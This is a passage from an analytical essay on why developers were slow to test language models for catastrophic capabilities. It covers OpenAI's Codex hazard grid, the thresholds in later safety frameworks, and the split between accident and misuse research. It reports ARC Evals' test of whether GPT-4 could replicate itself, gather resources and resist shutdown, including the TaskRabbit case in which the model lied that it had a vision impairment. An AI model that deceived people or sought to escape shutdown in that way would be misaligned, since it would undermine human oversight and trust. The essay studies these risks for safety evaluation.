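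"The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence" (2018) covered only malicious use, and only technology that already existed or was plausible within five years. That period ended in February 2023, one month before OpenAI announced GPT-4. Leaving out a language model that could coach a novice through laboratory work was therefore a fair forecast. But the forecast did not help anyone preparing for 2024, and the researchers who assessed GPT-2 and GPT-3 looked even less far ahead.

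In December 2021, Laura Weidinger and colleagues at DeepMind came closer to the later concerns with a taxonomy of 21 risks from language models in six groups, one of them malicious uses. That group included disinformation, fraud, surveillance and censorship, and help with writing code for cyberattacks or weapons. It mentioned weapons only as something a model might help to program. The taxonomy also sorted risks by kind, not by the number of people they could kill, so it gave testers no particular reason to begin with weapons.

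### A question from a weapons conference

The best evidence that someone could have asked about catastrophic misuse earlier comes from chemistry. The Swiss government set up a conference series on scientific developments that might affect the treaties banning chemical and biological weapons. The series involves Spiez Laboratory, Switzerland's institute for protection against nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. The company Collaborations Pharmaceuticals was invited to talk at the 2021 meeting about how drug-discovery AI could be misused.

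The company's researchers later admitted that the thought had never occurred to them, even while working on Ebola and neurotoxins. Their software proposed new molecules for medicines and normally avoided toxic ones. For the talk, they set it to look for toxic molecules instead. In less than six hours, it proposed 40,000 that met their target score. These included known chemical warfare agents, which had not been in the training data, and new molecules that the software predicted would be even more toxic.

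The researchers made none of the molecules and did not check whether anyone could. They thought that getting one made might not be too big a step, because hundreds of companies synthesise chemicals to order and are poorly regulated. Von Csefalvay (2022), in *A different shade of grey*, replied that AI inventing chemical weapons was an "unreasonable spectre", and added that the world already has enough such agents. The remark is flippant, but the objection is serious. If the known agents are deadly enough for any attacker, a longer list of candidates adds little, and the threat depends on how hard one is to make and use. The software had helped with ideation, and the exercise provided no evidence about the other four stages above.

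The exercise is therefore a weak measure of danger, and more useful as an example of how such questions come up. The company had the software, the expertise and a spare server, and once somebody had asked the question, a few hours of computing were enough. The question came from people whose work starts with the weapon and who look for technologies that might contribute to it. The researchers would quite possibly never have asked it themselves.

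OpenAI had also brought in outside specialists, but they did not have the same effect, perhaps for two reasons. The organizers of the Swiss conference asked what the software could contribute to a weapon, whereas the Middlebury centre was studying what extremists could do with GPT-2 online. The chemists' software was also already good at the relevant task. If OpenAI had received the same invitation in 2019, it would have had little to report about GPT-2. We therefore can't use this case to separate the effect of a missing threat model from that of a weak language model. It does show that ignorance of the threat was enough to stop people from testing a capable model, because the drug-discovery researchers already had everything else they needed before the invitation came.

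The two fields had some contact. The chemists held up GPT-3, with its waiting list, content filters and monitoring for abuse, as an example for their own field to follow in controlling access to models. OpenAI could also have taken up the conference's question.

### The pathway as a condition

OpenAI now builds the backward reasoning into its rules. Its 2025 policy counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or if the economic damage runs to hundreds of billions of dollars. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

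1. *Plausible*: someone can identify a causal pathway by which frontier AI would enable a severe harm.
2. *Measurable*: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
3. *Severe*: at least one plausible threat model ends in harm on the scale just described.
4. *Net new*: people could not already do the same thing, on that scale or at that cost, with existing tools such as those of 2021 and no frontier AI.
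5. *Instantaneous or irremediable*: people feel the harm at once, or nobody has a feasible way to put it right.

Three areas qualified in 2025: biological and chemical weapons, cyberattack, and AI that improves AI. For each, OpenAI keeps a threat model and sets a level of ability that triggers safeguards. It also accepts that past experience is a limited guide and that it may need safeguards against harms that have never happened. In 2019 and 2020, by contrast, it found the lack of observed misuse somewhat reassuring.

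Machine-written propaganda, the main worry about GPT-2, would fail these criteria on severity. It is measurable, as the Cornell surveys showed, and might count as net new, since the fourth criterion mentions cost and a model makes propaganda cheaper. The 2025 revision removed persuasion from the abilities that OpenAI tracks, on the grounds that its risks did not fit the criteria. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer saw mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. OpenAI still bans political manipulation with its products and investigates influence operations, but outside this policy. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026), a separate document that explains how the company's practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, lists harmful manipulation in its contents.

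The early researchers' approach left out catastrophes, but a rule that begins with catastrophes leaves out most of what they studied. An organisation that used only the 2025 criteria in 2019 might well have released GPT-2 at once, without surveying whether people believed the articles the model generated.

The older and newer threat models overlap most on cyberattacks. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues imagined software that, within five years, could find new security flaws and write the code to exploit them. It took about eight years for a language model to do this well enough to reach the top level of OpenAI's policy. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes a model that found unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and operating system and turned them into working attacks. The company said its safeguards had to cover severe harm from both malicious users and unauthorised actions by the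 model itself. Brundage and colleagues had left the second outside their scope.

These criteria may change. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI said in August 2026 that it was rewriting the policy because its models were reaching levels that were only hypothetical when it was written. OpenAI still used the existing criteria for Astra in September.

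The written requirement came too late to explain why testing began. ARC Evals had tested text-davinci-003 on parts of the task of copying itself by early 2023, more than two years before OpenAI made a causal pathway one of its criteria. In 2025 OpenAI still considered the threat models for self-copying too immature for its most closely tracked category, so it listed the ability for further research. ARC Evals had needed only a rough list of the steps involved, and a reason to try them, to run one of the first catastrophic capability tests of a language model.

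## Thresholds: what result would have stopped a release

A *threshold* is a test result, fixed in advance, that obliges the developer to act, for example by delaying a release. Without one, somebody still has to decide what to do with the result after the test is run. A test that can't change a decision is easy to leave out, and perhaps researchers before 2022 did not test for catastrophic capabilities because no developer had set a threshold for them.

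Much of what developers published in those years described risks or capabilities without saying what result would stop a release. OpenAI was concerned that GPT-2 could mass-produce fake news, but it named no measurement for that harm. Benchmarks provided measurements, but no consequence was attached to the scores. *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code* (Chen, Tworek and colleagues, 2021) reported that OpenAI's code-writing model Codex solved 28.8% of 164 programming problems at the first attempt, while GPT-3 solved none, but nobody had said what score would be too high. A monitoring trigger does carry a consequence, but the developer acts only after people have begun to misuse a model they already have.

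### GPT-2 and evidence of misuse

*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* gives OpenAI's reasons for releasing the full GPT-2: minimal evidence of misuse so far, the beneficial uses it had seen, and what it had learned from partners and from discussions about publication norms. None of these was a capability measurement that could have stopped the release.

OpenAI came closest to setting a rule when it said that finding misuse in the wild would affect the timing of releases and require it to alert the people affected. It didn't say how much misuse would delay a release, or for how long. It also wanted a detector of machine-written text to reach a certain accuracy, but this was never a condition of release, since it published the full model with a detector that fell short.

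OpenAI had reasonable grounds for not basing the release decision on GPT-2's abilities. It had already described the model and published the smaller versions, so motivated people could build their own, and a group at Brown University had done so and published the result. Withholding the model therefore achieved less each month, regardless of what it could do.

Watching for misuse is a reasonable way to handle spam, because the first few cases do limited damage and a developer can learn from them before releasing something stronger. It works badly for a catastrophe, where even the first case has to be prevented. OpenAI also could not recall GPT-2 once people had downloaded it.

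### How OpenAI rated the hazards of Codex

OpenAI came much closer to a threshold with Codex, which it trained on public code and which became the basis of the programming assistant GitHub Copilot. Chen and colleagues summarised the company's hazard analysis in 2021. Khlaaf, Mishkin and colleagues published the method in July 2022 in *A Hazard Analysis Framework for Code Synthesis Large Language Models*.

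Hazard analysis comes from industries where a failure can kill people. Engineers list what could go wrong and under what conditions, then estimate how likely and severe each hazard is. They usually know what their system can do before they start. Nobody fully understood what a language model could do or how it would fail, so Khlaaf and colleagues evaluated Codex's capabilities before analyzing its hazards. They granted that this order might seem counter-intuitive.

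The capability evaluation relied on an expert's reading of Codex's output. Codex could usually keep track of two or three related variables, but struggled with four or more. It failed every task with several processes running at once and sharing data. It did best on problems that fit into a single function, but designing software from the requirements for something like an aircraft was far beyond it. Chen and colleagues found a similar limit when they chained simple operations in one instruction. Each extra operation cut the success rate by a factor of roughly two to three.

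The team gave each hazard a severity from 1 to 4 and a probability from A to E. It took the probability scale from a US Department of Defense safety standard, but wrote new severity categories because the usual ones left out harms such as discrimination and radicalisation. The two ratings form a risk index, such as 2B, and a decision table gives the decision for each index. The grid below shows these decisions with slightly shortened severity categories.

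| Severity | Frequent (A) | Probable (B) | Occasional (C) | Remote (D) | Improbable (E) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Catastrophic: death, permanent total disability, direct harm, loss of the system, irreversible environmental damage | Stop | Stop | Stop | Executives decide | Review |
| 2. Critical: permanent partial disability; injury, manipulation, radicalisation or discrimination that may put several people in hospital; serious errors affecting many people | Stop | Stop | Executives decide | Executives decide | Review |
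| 3. Major: injury or serious error affecting a few people | Stop | Executives decide | Executives decide | Review | Review |
| 4. Minor: injury or error with no long-term harm | Review | Review | Accept | Accept | Accept |

"Stop" is short for "stop operations and rectify immediately". "Executives decide" means the risk is undesirable and upper management must accept or reject it. "Review" means the risk is acceptable after management reviews it, and "Accept" means it is acceptable without review. Six of the 20 combinations require a halt, so by 2022 OpenAI researchers had written a rule that could stop a product.

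### Weapons at 1E, bias at 2B

Khlaaf and colleagues illustrated the method with three hazards. One was that Codex might help a state or political group build weapons or aerospace systems. In the scenario, someone gives the model a general description of such a system, and it successfully writes some of the software. This could kill civilians and soldiers, so they rated the severity 1. But Codex could handle only narrow, tightly specified tasks, so they rated the probability E, improbable. The resulting index was 1E, which is acceptable with management review according to the table.

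The proposed controls would limit how often people could query the model and how many helper functions it would generate. With these controls, the rating changed from 1E to 3E, a reduction in severity but not in probability. This is odd, because a limit on queries might make a weapon harder to build but wouldn't make it less deadly. The severity rating may have been lowered because the probability was already at the bottom of the scale. The change didn't affect the decision, since both ratings require management review.

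Another entry covered biased completions. For example, Codex might suggest code that assumes there are only two genders, and a programmer might build that assumption into an application. Khlaaf and colleagues rated this hazard 2B, critical and probable, partly because the harm would fall on particular groups. Under the table, a 2B risk is unacceptable and requires a halt. Usage policies, blocked outputs, documentation and more careful selection of training data lowered the rating to 2C, which still left the decision to executives. The third hazard, that Codex would continue buggy code with more bugs, also went from 2B to 2C.

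The move from B to C allowed operations to continue, yet Khlaaf and colleagues called it an open question how much any control lowers the index. A team also set the ratings by judgement, and no test result required it to move the weapons entry from E to D. The capability evaluation offered an obvious candidate for that trigger, such as writing a working program of several parts from a general description. Specifying that result would have created a threshold for a catastrophic capability, because the table required executives to decide at 1D and OpenAI to stop at 1C.

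### Why catastrophe stayed low on the list

The ranking depended on how probable each harm was with the model OpenAI had at the time. This was sensible for deciding whether to offer Codex in 2021, since users would encounter biased code and Codex could not have designed a missile. But a rating of "improbable" doesn't show how long it will stay accurate. Khlaaf and colleagues knew this. They warned that the danger might grow as the model advanced and asked for continuous evaluation of its capabilities, but did not say what result would change the rating.

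The top severity category also began at a single death, so it could not distinguish one death from thousands. Suppose one hazard has a 1-in-100 chance of killing one person, and another has a 1-in-10,000 chance of killing 10,000 people. The expected number of deaths is 0.01 for the first and 1 for the second, a hundred times as many. Both fall in the top category and the first is more probable, so the method could never rank the second higher.

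Read literally, the category includes even lesser harms, because it covers "direct harm", which Khlaaf and colleagues define broadly enough to include abusive text that makes someone suffer. They surely did not mean to equate this with a nuclear attack, and they rated bias a 2, but the wording shows how little of the scale they had reserved for very large disasters.

A coarse top severity category causes problems in the right-hand column of the grid, where an improbable accident with one victim and an improbable attack with a million both need only a review by management. Extreme harms tend to start out in that column. The coarseness does no damage at the left of the grid, where harms are more likely, because a company should stop selling a product that occasionally kills someone, whether or not a worse accident is possible.

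Khlaaf and colleagues did consider catastrophe. Their list of pressing hazards included "malicious laymen" who use a model to build complex aerospace, nuclear or defence technology. Such an attacker has little skill but could do as much harm as a state, and OpenAI's earlier three tiers had not included one. The missing threat model therefore explains less by 2022 than it does for 2019. OpenAI researchers had by then described the attacker, though not the steps of an attack, and had a rule for stopping operations. They inferred that the risk was low from Codex's general limits as a programmer.

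### The malware tests

OpenAI did run experiments on cyberattacks. Chen and colleagues asked Codex to write malicious code and found that it did poorly at injection attacks, in which crafted input makes a database or server run an attacker's commands. It easily wrote code to encrypt every file in a directory, which is one component of ransomware. It was worse than even rudimentary scanning software at finding security flaws, and it offered no advantage over an ordinary language model for phishing messages.

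"Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code" concluded that Codex did not "materially lower the barrier to entry for malware development". This was a judgment about uplift, based on the model being no more efficient or effective than the tools attackers already had. The paper also came close to the modern idea of elicitation. It counted a model as capable of a task if clever prompting, or fine-tuning on a fairly small amount of data, could get the model to do it. But the researchers used this definition to study whether Codex wrote worse code than it could, rather than to find the most dangerous code it could write.

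Chen and colleagues expected the situation to change as models became stronger, and called for continued study and better safeguards. They predicted that sufficiently capable models would excel at finding context-dependent flaws that simple scanners miss, and warned that access limits and abuse monitoring might become relatively less effective. OpenAI's Astra later showed that their forecast was good.

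The word "materially" had no figure behind it. OpenAI could have turned the comparison with scanning software into a workable threshold by promising, for example, to delay any successor that found more serious flaws than the scanners did. The company had an attack in mind, a test and a baseline, and its researchers were writing about when to stop operations. This case is the strongest evidence that a missing threshold mattered separately from the other gaps, because the test went ahead but the next team had no result to watch for.

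### The thresholds of 2023

ARC Evals tested text-davinci-003 and GPT-4 before Anthropic released the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The lack of thresholds can't by itself explain why nobody had tested for catastrophic capabilities earlier, because testing began without them. Thresholds probably did more to make testing routine than to start it.

According to GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's first policy set out capability levels and the safeguards each would require, which the company called AI Safety Levels. If Anthropic could not put the safeguards in place before reaching the next level, it would pause development and deployment. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) records that the early rules called for comprehensive testing every three months, a set share of computing power for elicitation, and a sixfold buffer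 between a tested model and the dangerous level.

OpenAI followed in December 2023 with a trial version of its Preparedness Framework, which graded models from low to critical in each area of risk and ruled out releasing any model still above medium after safeguards. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, a review of 12 companies' policies by the nonprofit SaferAI, notes that the trial version also planned a workstream to look for new kinds of risk, because OpenAI thought its list was "almost certainly not exhaustive". No company committed to such a process in the later policies that SaferAI reviewed.

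These policies name a dangerous ability and tie safeguards to whether a model has it or is close to having it, whereas the Codex analysis began with how probable a harm was at the time. A company can therefore write a rule and build a test for an ability that no existing model has. Under the Codex method, the same ability would have stayed at 1E until someone changed the rating.

The Codex grid was crude, but it combined severity and probability, and that combination was also lost. SaferAI found that none of the 12 companies expressed the risk it would tolerate in both terms. OpenAI, for instance, defines severe harm partly in numbers but doesn't say what chance of it would be acceptable.

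### Vague and movable thresholds

SaferAI's reviewers gave eight of the 12 companies 10% or less for setting numerical thresholds. Company policies typically refer to "meaningful uplift" without saying how much is meaningful, and "materially" in the Codex paper has the same problem. OpenAI's threshold for AI that improves AI is more definite. It requires a gain as large as that from o1 to its successor o3, in a fifth of the time such progress took in 2024, sustained for several months. The review scores published commitments, so a company with a vague policy could still be careful in practice.

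Some thresholds have become vaguer. Google DeepMind's policy once gave twice the 2020–2024 pace as an example of substantially accelerated AI research, but a later version refers only to "historical rates". The policy also began to let the company justify a release partly by how little risk the model adds to what competitors already offer. In xAI's policy, several commitments changed from "would" in February 2025 to "may" by August. SaferAI accepts that such changes can reflect learning, but points out that when a company gives no reasons, outsiders can't tell whether they do.

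Some of Anthropic's reasons for changing its thresholds are good. Under its first policy, a model's ability to copy itself and survive on its own would trigger stronger safeguards. In October 2024 the company downgraded this trigger to a checkpoint for more testing. It explained that it had chosen the trigger to have a threshold in place while it worked out what the threats were, and had since decided that the abilities it had described didn't justify the stronger safeguards. A threshold written for GPT-2 in 2019 would very likely have needed the same kind of correction.

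In that revision Anthropic also stopped relying on tests specified in advance, which it said could miss new risks or be too cautious. It instead required an argument that a model was sufficiently far from each threshold. This is more flexible, but it makes a threshold less useful, because people judge the argument after they know the result. In February 2026 the company dropped its commitment to pause regardless of what other developers do. It argued that if careful developers stop while others continue, the least careful ones set the pace of development.

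The policy in force since July 2026 has four thresholds. Two concern chemical and biological weapons. One is for helping people with basic technical training make known types, and the other is for replacing the scarce experts needed to develop new ones. The third covers AI systems with enough access and skill to commit sabotage that makes a later catastrophe more likely. The fourth covers automated research and is the best example of how hard a threshold can be to apply.

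A model meets the automated research threshold if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. The threshold is also met if Anthropic observes or expects AI progress at double the baseline rate, meaning two years' progress in one, and automation is plausibly a substantial cause. In Anthropic's example, computing power and algorithmic efficiency each improve threefold in a normal year, for a combined 9-fold gain, so a doubled rate would give an 81-fold gain (9 × 9). The trend must also look likely to accelerate further. Anthropic revised this definition in April and again in July, and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

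In November 2026 people disagreed about whether Anthropic had crossed the threshold for automated R&D. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already passed the threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, reports that METR calculated from Anthropic's private figures that progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.97, but that most of the researchers involved on both sides leaned towards thinking the threshold had not yet been crossed. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, concluded from METR's published findings that it had.

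On 10 November Anthropic told US financial regulators that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models". Zinner, who quotes the filing, found no separate announcement. A day earlier, the company had said that its newest released model did not meet the threshold, though it was uncertain. The two statements are compatible because the policy counts both expected and observed progress. Counting expected progress lets the company act before the evidence is complete, an advantage the Codex ratings lacked. But outsiders have little evidence against which to check the company's expectations. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence the evaluators found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers.

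Meeting the threshold commits Anthropic to ambitious security research, comprehensive logging of its AI development, systematic checks of its models' behaviour, and reports with outside review. The policy requires a delay only in certain cases, for example when the company can't yet make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model. In other cases Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" a pause.

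## Autonomy: the model as a tool and the model as an actor

Some of Anthropic's past and present thresholds concern things a model would do by itself, such as copying itself or committing sabotage, whereas misuse requires a person to misuse the model. So another possible explanation for the delay is how researchers had divided the subject. Some studied people who use AI to do harm, and others studied AI systems that do harm by accident. Neither group tested language models for *autonomy*, which is the ability to pursue a goal over many steps with tools and without a person directing each step.

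### Accidents and misuse

*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016), the best-known account of accidents, defines an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges because designers gave a machine-learning system the wrong objective, were careless about how it learns, or made some other mistake in building it. Its running example is an office cleaning robot. If the robot is rewarded only for moving a box across the room, it may knock over a vase because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. If it is rewarded for seeing no mess, it may disable its vision. While trying out ways to mop, it may put a wet mop in an electrical outlet.

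Research on accidents was largely about training. To stop a robot from breaking a vase, a designer could penalise it for every difference between the room now and the room at the start, but the robot would then also resist changes that people make. A more careful penalty compares the room with how it would look if the robot had done nothing, but doing nothing isn't always harmless, for example when the robot is carrying a heavy box. Researchers could study such problems in small experiments with *reinforcement learning*, in which a program learns by trial and error from rewards, so they didn't need to find out everything a finished product could do.

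Amodei and colleagues also gave a reason to worry less about language models. They expected accidents to matter more as systems became more autonomous and acted in more complex surroundings. They wrote that systems that only give people recommendations, such as speech systems, had "relatively limited potential to cause harm". That was a fair description of language technology in 2016.

Two years later, Brundage and colleagues surveyed digital, physical and political threats, but only those in which a person or organisation uses AI, or compromises an AI system, to undermine someone else's security. They left unintended harm to the AI safety literature, citing the 2016 paper as part of it. They also left out harm that arises between parties who do not intend it, such as developers who neglect safety because they are racing each other, although they called such threats urgent.

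Dario Amodei and Jacob Steinhardt co-wrote both works, so the split can't have come from two communities unaware of each other. It was a practical and sensible division of labour, because the remedies differ. A company can stop a malicious customer by closing an account, but that doesn't fix a badly chosen objective.

However, the division is based on intent, which is not the deciding factor in some cases. In 2023 ARC Evals mentioned an anonymous user who had connected ChatGPT to the internet, let it run code, and given it the goal of destroying humanity. The user at least claimed to want harm, so the case fits the 2018 definition of misuse. But the danger depended on how far the model could get by itself, which neither line of research had been measuring.

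### Four works and what they left to others

In *Alignment of Language Agents*, Kenton, Everitt and colleagues (2021) observed that safety researchers had mostly assumed a system that acts on a person's behalf, often in the physical world, and had paid little attention to systems that only produce text. They suggested that this was because such systems seemed unable to do serious harm. They disagreed, arguing that a language system might deceive or manipulate people, and that a sufficiently intelligent one might persuade someone to connect it to machinery. But their subject was harm from design faults, so they set malicious use aside and referred to the 2018 survey.

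*Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*, the DeepMind taxonomy by Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues, came out later in 2021. It excluded risks that depend on capabilities several years away. For some of these risks, it referred readers to the AI safety literature, including the paper by Kenton and colleagues. Four of that paper's six authors had also worked on the taxonomy.

| Work | Main subject | Left out | Work cited on the omitted part |
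|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei and colleagues, 2016 | Accidents, mainly in systems that learn to act | Security, privacy, fairness, economic and military effects | Separate literatures on each |
| Brundage and colleagues, 2018 | People who use or compromise AI to do harm | Unintended harm | AI safety research, including Amodei and colleagues |
| Kenton and colleagues, 2021 | Unintended harm from systems that produce text | Malicious use | Brundage and colleagues |
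| Weidinger and colleagues, 2021 | Risks of language models, malicious use included | Risks that need much stronger models | AI safety research, including Kenton and colleagues |

Each omission is reasonable on its own, since no paper can cover everything. But a reader who followed the references between these works would have found descriptions of how a language model might go wrong, but no test of what an existing model could do by itself.

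*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021), a Stanford University report with separate parts on misuse and AI safety, came close to asking for a test for catastrophic capabilities. In the safety part, Tamkin, Keeling and colleagues wrote that reinforcement learning had dominated the field for a decade, but warned that a model trained only to predict text might still come to behave in goal-directed ways, because the people who wrote the text had goals. They wanted researchers to describe and forecast what current models could do, and explained why this would be hard. GPT-3, for example, got much better at addition when someone put commas in the numbers, so a failed attempt doesn't prove that a model lacks an ability.

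OpenAI came closer still in December 2021 with a model that could search the web to answer questions. *WebGPT* (2021) describes how such a model, if it could fill in online forms, could edit Wikipedia to create a reliable-looking source for its own answer. If it stumbled on this trick during training, the training would probably reinforce it. OpenAI rated the actual risk as very low because the model could only send queries to a search engine and follow existing links, and its abilities seemed far below what it would need to get around those limits. OpenAI thought developers should have to meet a higher standard of proof before giving much more capable models access to the web, and it suggested "tripwire tests" to catch bad behaviour early.

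By the end of 2021, OpenAI had a language model that took actions, a description of how those actions could do harm, and the idea of a test. The harm described, a false Wikipedia entry, was small. OpenAI inferred from the model's general weakness that the larger danger was remote, as it had with weapons in the Codex analysis, and left the testing for later models.

### How ARC Evals chose its question

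ARC Evals began as a project of the Alignment Research Center (ARC). Beth Barnes ran it. She had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI on alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what people intend. Paul Christiano, who headed ARC and co-wrote the 2016 paper on accidents, advised the project. In *Crash Testing GPT-4*, a 2023 interview with Barnes in the magazine *Asterisk*, the interviewer says the team was working on models with tools by the summer of 2022.

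The team worked backwards from a catastrophe:

1. It looked for a plausible threat model for the next few generations of models.
2. It worked out which properties a model would need for that threat model to come true.
3. It turned those properties into concrete tasks, concentrating on the hardest steps.
4. It set a threshold. If a model fell short, the testers could rule out that threat model for the time being. If it did not, the developer would need stronger safeguards or some other argument that the model was safe.

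In a 2024 podcast interview with Daniel Filan, *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes*, Barnes explained why test tasks are less realistic than the threats they stand for. The most realistic task might take a model several weeks and cost tens of thousands of dollars in computing, so testers look for shorter and cheaper substitutes. They also can't let a model commit real crimes. Every substitution makes it less certain that success on the task means danger in the world, or that failure means safety.

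The team settled on the question of *autonomous replication*, or whether a model could keep running on a rented server, obtain money and computing power, and use them to make more copies of itself. Many of the team's threat models included a stage in which a model gains resources, spreads and becomes hard to shut down. The team also expected this ability to appear before more exotic ones. A model is unlikely to be able to redesign itself if, like text-davinci-003, it can't add a small feature to its own software without deleting its files.

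Barnes gave *Asterisk* a more general reason for looking at models that act alone. Most technologies need a person to decide each time to use them, which limits the damage they can do. An agent that seeks power and needs no person to operate it doesn't have that limit.

The threshold was cautious in assuming that no one would resist, so a model could cross it and still be easy for people to find and switch off. It was also narrow, because a model might be able to help someone build a biological weapon and still be very bad at running a server. Barnes said that the two dangers were linked, since a model trying to seize power might give instructions for a weapon to "some confused humans". But this link only concerns a model that is already trying to seize power, so a test of replication can't replace a test of weapons advice.

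The method also avoided the division between accidents and misuse. Testers gave the model its goal and tried to get it to succeed, so they didn't have to settle who would want a model to copy itself, or why. The ability would matter whether a thief or a prankster had started the process or nobody had intended it. Barnes said that even a model's refusal to try wouldn't have reassured her much.

The fourth step was the least developed. ARC Evals had defined a level of ability that it considered too dangerous, but in 2023 it was still drafting the accompanying standards, which would be voluntary for companies.

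### The test of GPT-4

OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card* (2023), a document on the model's risks and safeguards, describes the test. ARC connected GPT-4 to a simple program that let the model run code, reason in writing and hand tasks to copies of itself. ARC then investigated whether this program could earn more money, set up copies of itself and make itself more robust if it ran on a cloud service with a little money and an account for using a language model.

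The testers broke this down into smaller tasks. For example, they asked the model to install a freely available language model on a new server, make sensible plans that took account of its own vulnerabilities, carry out a phishing attack on a particular person, hide its traces on a server, and hire people online for small jobs.

According to ARC Evals, the testers ran any step that was safe and legal, gave the model the real result, and simulated the rest. Emails from the model that might do harm went to a researcher, who answered them according to written instructions. The testers also had no good software for connecting the model to the web, so a person acted as its browser, describing pages and clicking where its output specified. Barnes defended this by saying that other people were already building such software. That software existed by the time the interview appeared in June 2023.

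The model quickly grasped a complicated arrangement of servers and programs that Barnes later found hard to explain to people. It was much worse at using its knowledge, such as the steps of a phishing campaign. It would send the email before building the website that the email linked to.

OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was ineffective at replicating itself, gathering resources and avoiding shutdown, and concluded that it was "probably not yet capable" of doing these things autonomously. The conclusion was tentative because the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which ran the test, could not fine-tune the model and never had the version that OpenAI released. That version could take in more text and was in some cases better at solving problems. Weaknesses in both areas had limited the earlier versions. OpenAI acknowledged that no one could judge the matter reliably until ARC had tested the final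 model and done its own fine-tuning, but it released GPT-4 without that evidence.

The testers tried to make up for the lack of fine-tuning by correcting mistakes they thought fine-tuning would remove, such as the model describing text that wasn't there, and sometimes by having the model produce several options and picking the best. But Barnes told Filan that whenever the team patched one problem, the model failed in another way. The team had also forecast how soon outside users would get GPT-4 to do things the testers had thought impossible. In the following year, such discoveries were at the low end of the forecast. The conclusion about GPT-4 therefore seems to have been right, though the test alone couldn't have established this with certainty.

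The most famous part of the test is some of its weakest evidence. GPT-4 messaged a worker on TaskRabbit, a website for hiring people to do odd jobs, to get help with a CAPTCHA, a puzzle that websites use to keep out automated programs. The worker asked, half joking, whether it was a robot. The testers had prompted the model to reason out loud, and it wrote that it should hide that it was a robot and make up an excuse. It then told the worker that it had a vision impairment. The model did produce the lie, but the plan was largely the testers'. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) points out that they had supplied the TaskRabbit account and suggested hiring someone. Barnes said in 2024 that the team had been "messing around" and hadn't thought the episode significant.

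In December 2023 the team, by then called METR, published a fuller study, *Evaluating Language-Model Agents on Realistic Autonomous Tasks* (Kinniment, Sato and colleagues, 2023). It widened the question to "autonomous replication and adaptation", which includes coping with new obstacles. The team thought it highly unlikely that casual users could get the tested versions of GPT-4 and Claude anywhere near this level without fine-tuning. But it also found that better agent software made a large difference, and that a company's fine-tuning for unrelated purposes could significantly improve the relevant abilities and so unintentionally bring a model closer to that level.

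### Weapons tests did not need an autonomous model

A serious objection to the whole explanation is that catastrophic misuse does not require autonomy. A novice who asks a model for help growing a pathogen is using AI to undermine the security of others, which is what the 2018 survey set out to cover. Misuse researchers could have tested for weapons advice and help with cyberattacks without considering models that act alone.

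The dates support this objection. GPT-4 finished training in August 2022, and in the same month OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe it. More than 50 people eventually took part, with expertise in biological risk, chemistry, nuclear risk and cybersecurity, as well as older concerns such as fairness and disinformation. OpenAI doesn't say when the specialists in each field started, so the weapons experts may have joined a little later. But ARC's test was part of the same exercise, and there is no sign that the work on weapons had to wait for the work on autonomy.

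For weapons, the experts put a set of questions to GPT-4 and to ordinary search engines. They finished their research faster with the model, in some cases by several hours, without losing accuracy. OpenAI concluded that the information would be most useful to people with no formal scientific training. But many answers were too vague or impractical to use, and errors were more common in long responses and when the experts asked for multi-step instructions. The test roughly measured uplift under an ordinary misuse framing. Its main limit was that building a weapon takes much more than faster research.

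The security specialists found that GPT-4 could explain some flaws in a program if the code fit in its context window, but was poor at writing exploits for them. It could draft convincing phishing messages if someone gave it background on the target. It was less effective than existing tools at finding new flaws.

The division between accidents and misuse explains, at most, why nobody tested for autonomy. It doesn't explain why nobody tested for weapons advice, which had always fit the definition of misuse. Between GPT-3 and GPT-4, people came to have different misuses in mind, and biological weapons joined the list without any need to change the definition. OpenAI admitted that its way of finding experts probably favoured risks that were already "top of mind" in universities and AI companies.

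Researchers also kept distinguishing misuse from autonomous action after testing for catastrophic capabilities began. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (2024) separates human misuse from models that act autonomously in ways nobody wanted, and suggests that misuse may be easier to evaluate. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, also separate the two but regard both as potentially catastrophic. They argue that many current methods for making AI follow its users' intentions plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely. Since tests multiplied while people still used these categories, the categories themselves probably did not prevent earlier testing.

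One of OpenAI's chemistry tests shows how the dangers of misuse and autonomy can overlap. A tester connected GPT-4 to tools for searching the literature, looking up molecules, planning a synthesis and checking what was for sale. The tester chose the goal and the model worked through the steps, starting from a harmless leukaemia drug and finding alternatives that a person could buy. OpenAI noted that someone could use the same approach to look for substitutes for dangerous compounds. The more steps a model can manage alone, the less skill a malicious user needs, so a test of autonomy also provides some evidence about misuse.

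### Did the question have to wait for better models?

The other objection is that researchers treated language models as tools because the models were tools, and changed their framing when the models changed. This was roughly Barnes's view in 2023, when she said that the question of self-replication would hardly have made sense a few years earlier.

Kenton and colleagues cited recent progress in language models, such as GPT-3, as a reason to turn to systems that produce text. OpenAI discussed the risks of a model acting on the web once it had built one that could browse. In both cases, the concern followed the capability within about a year and a half.

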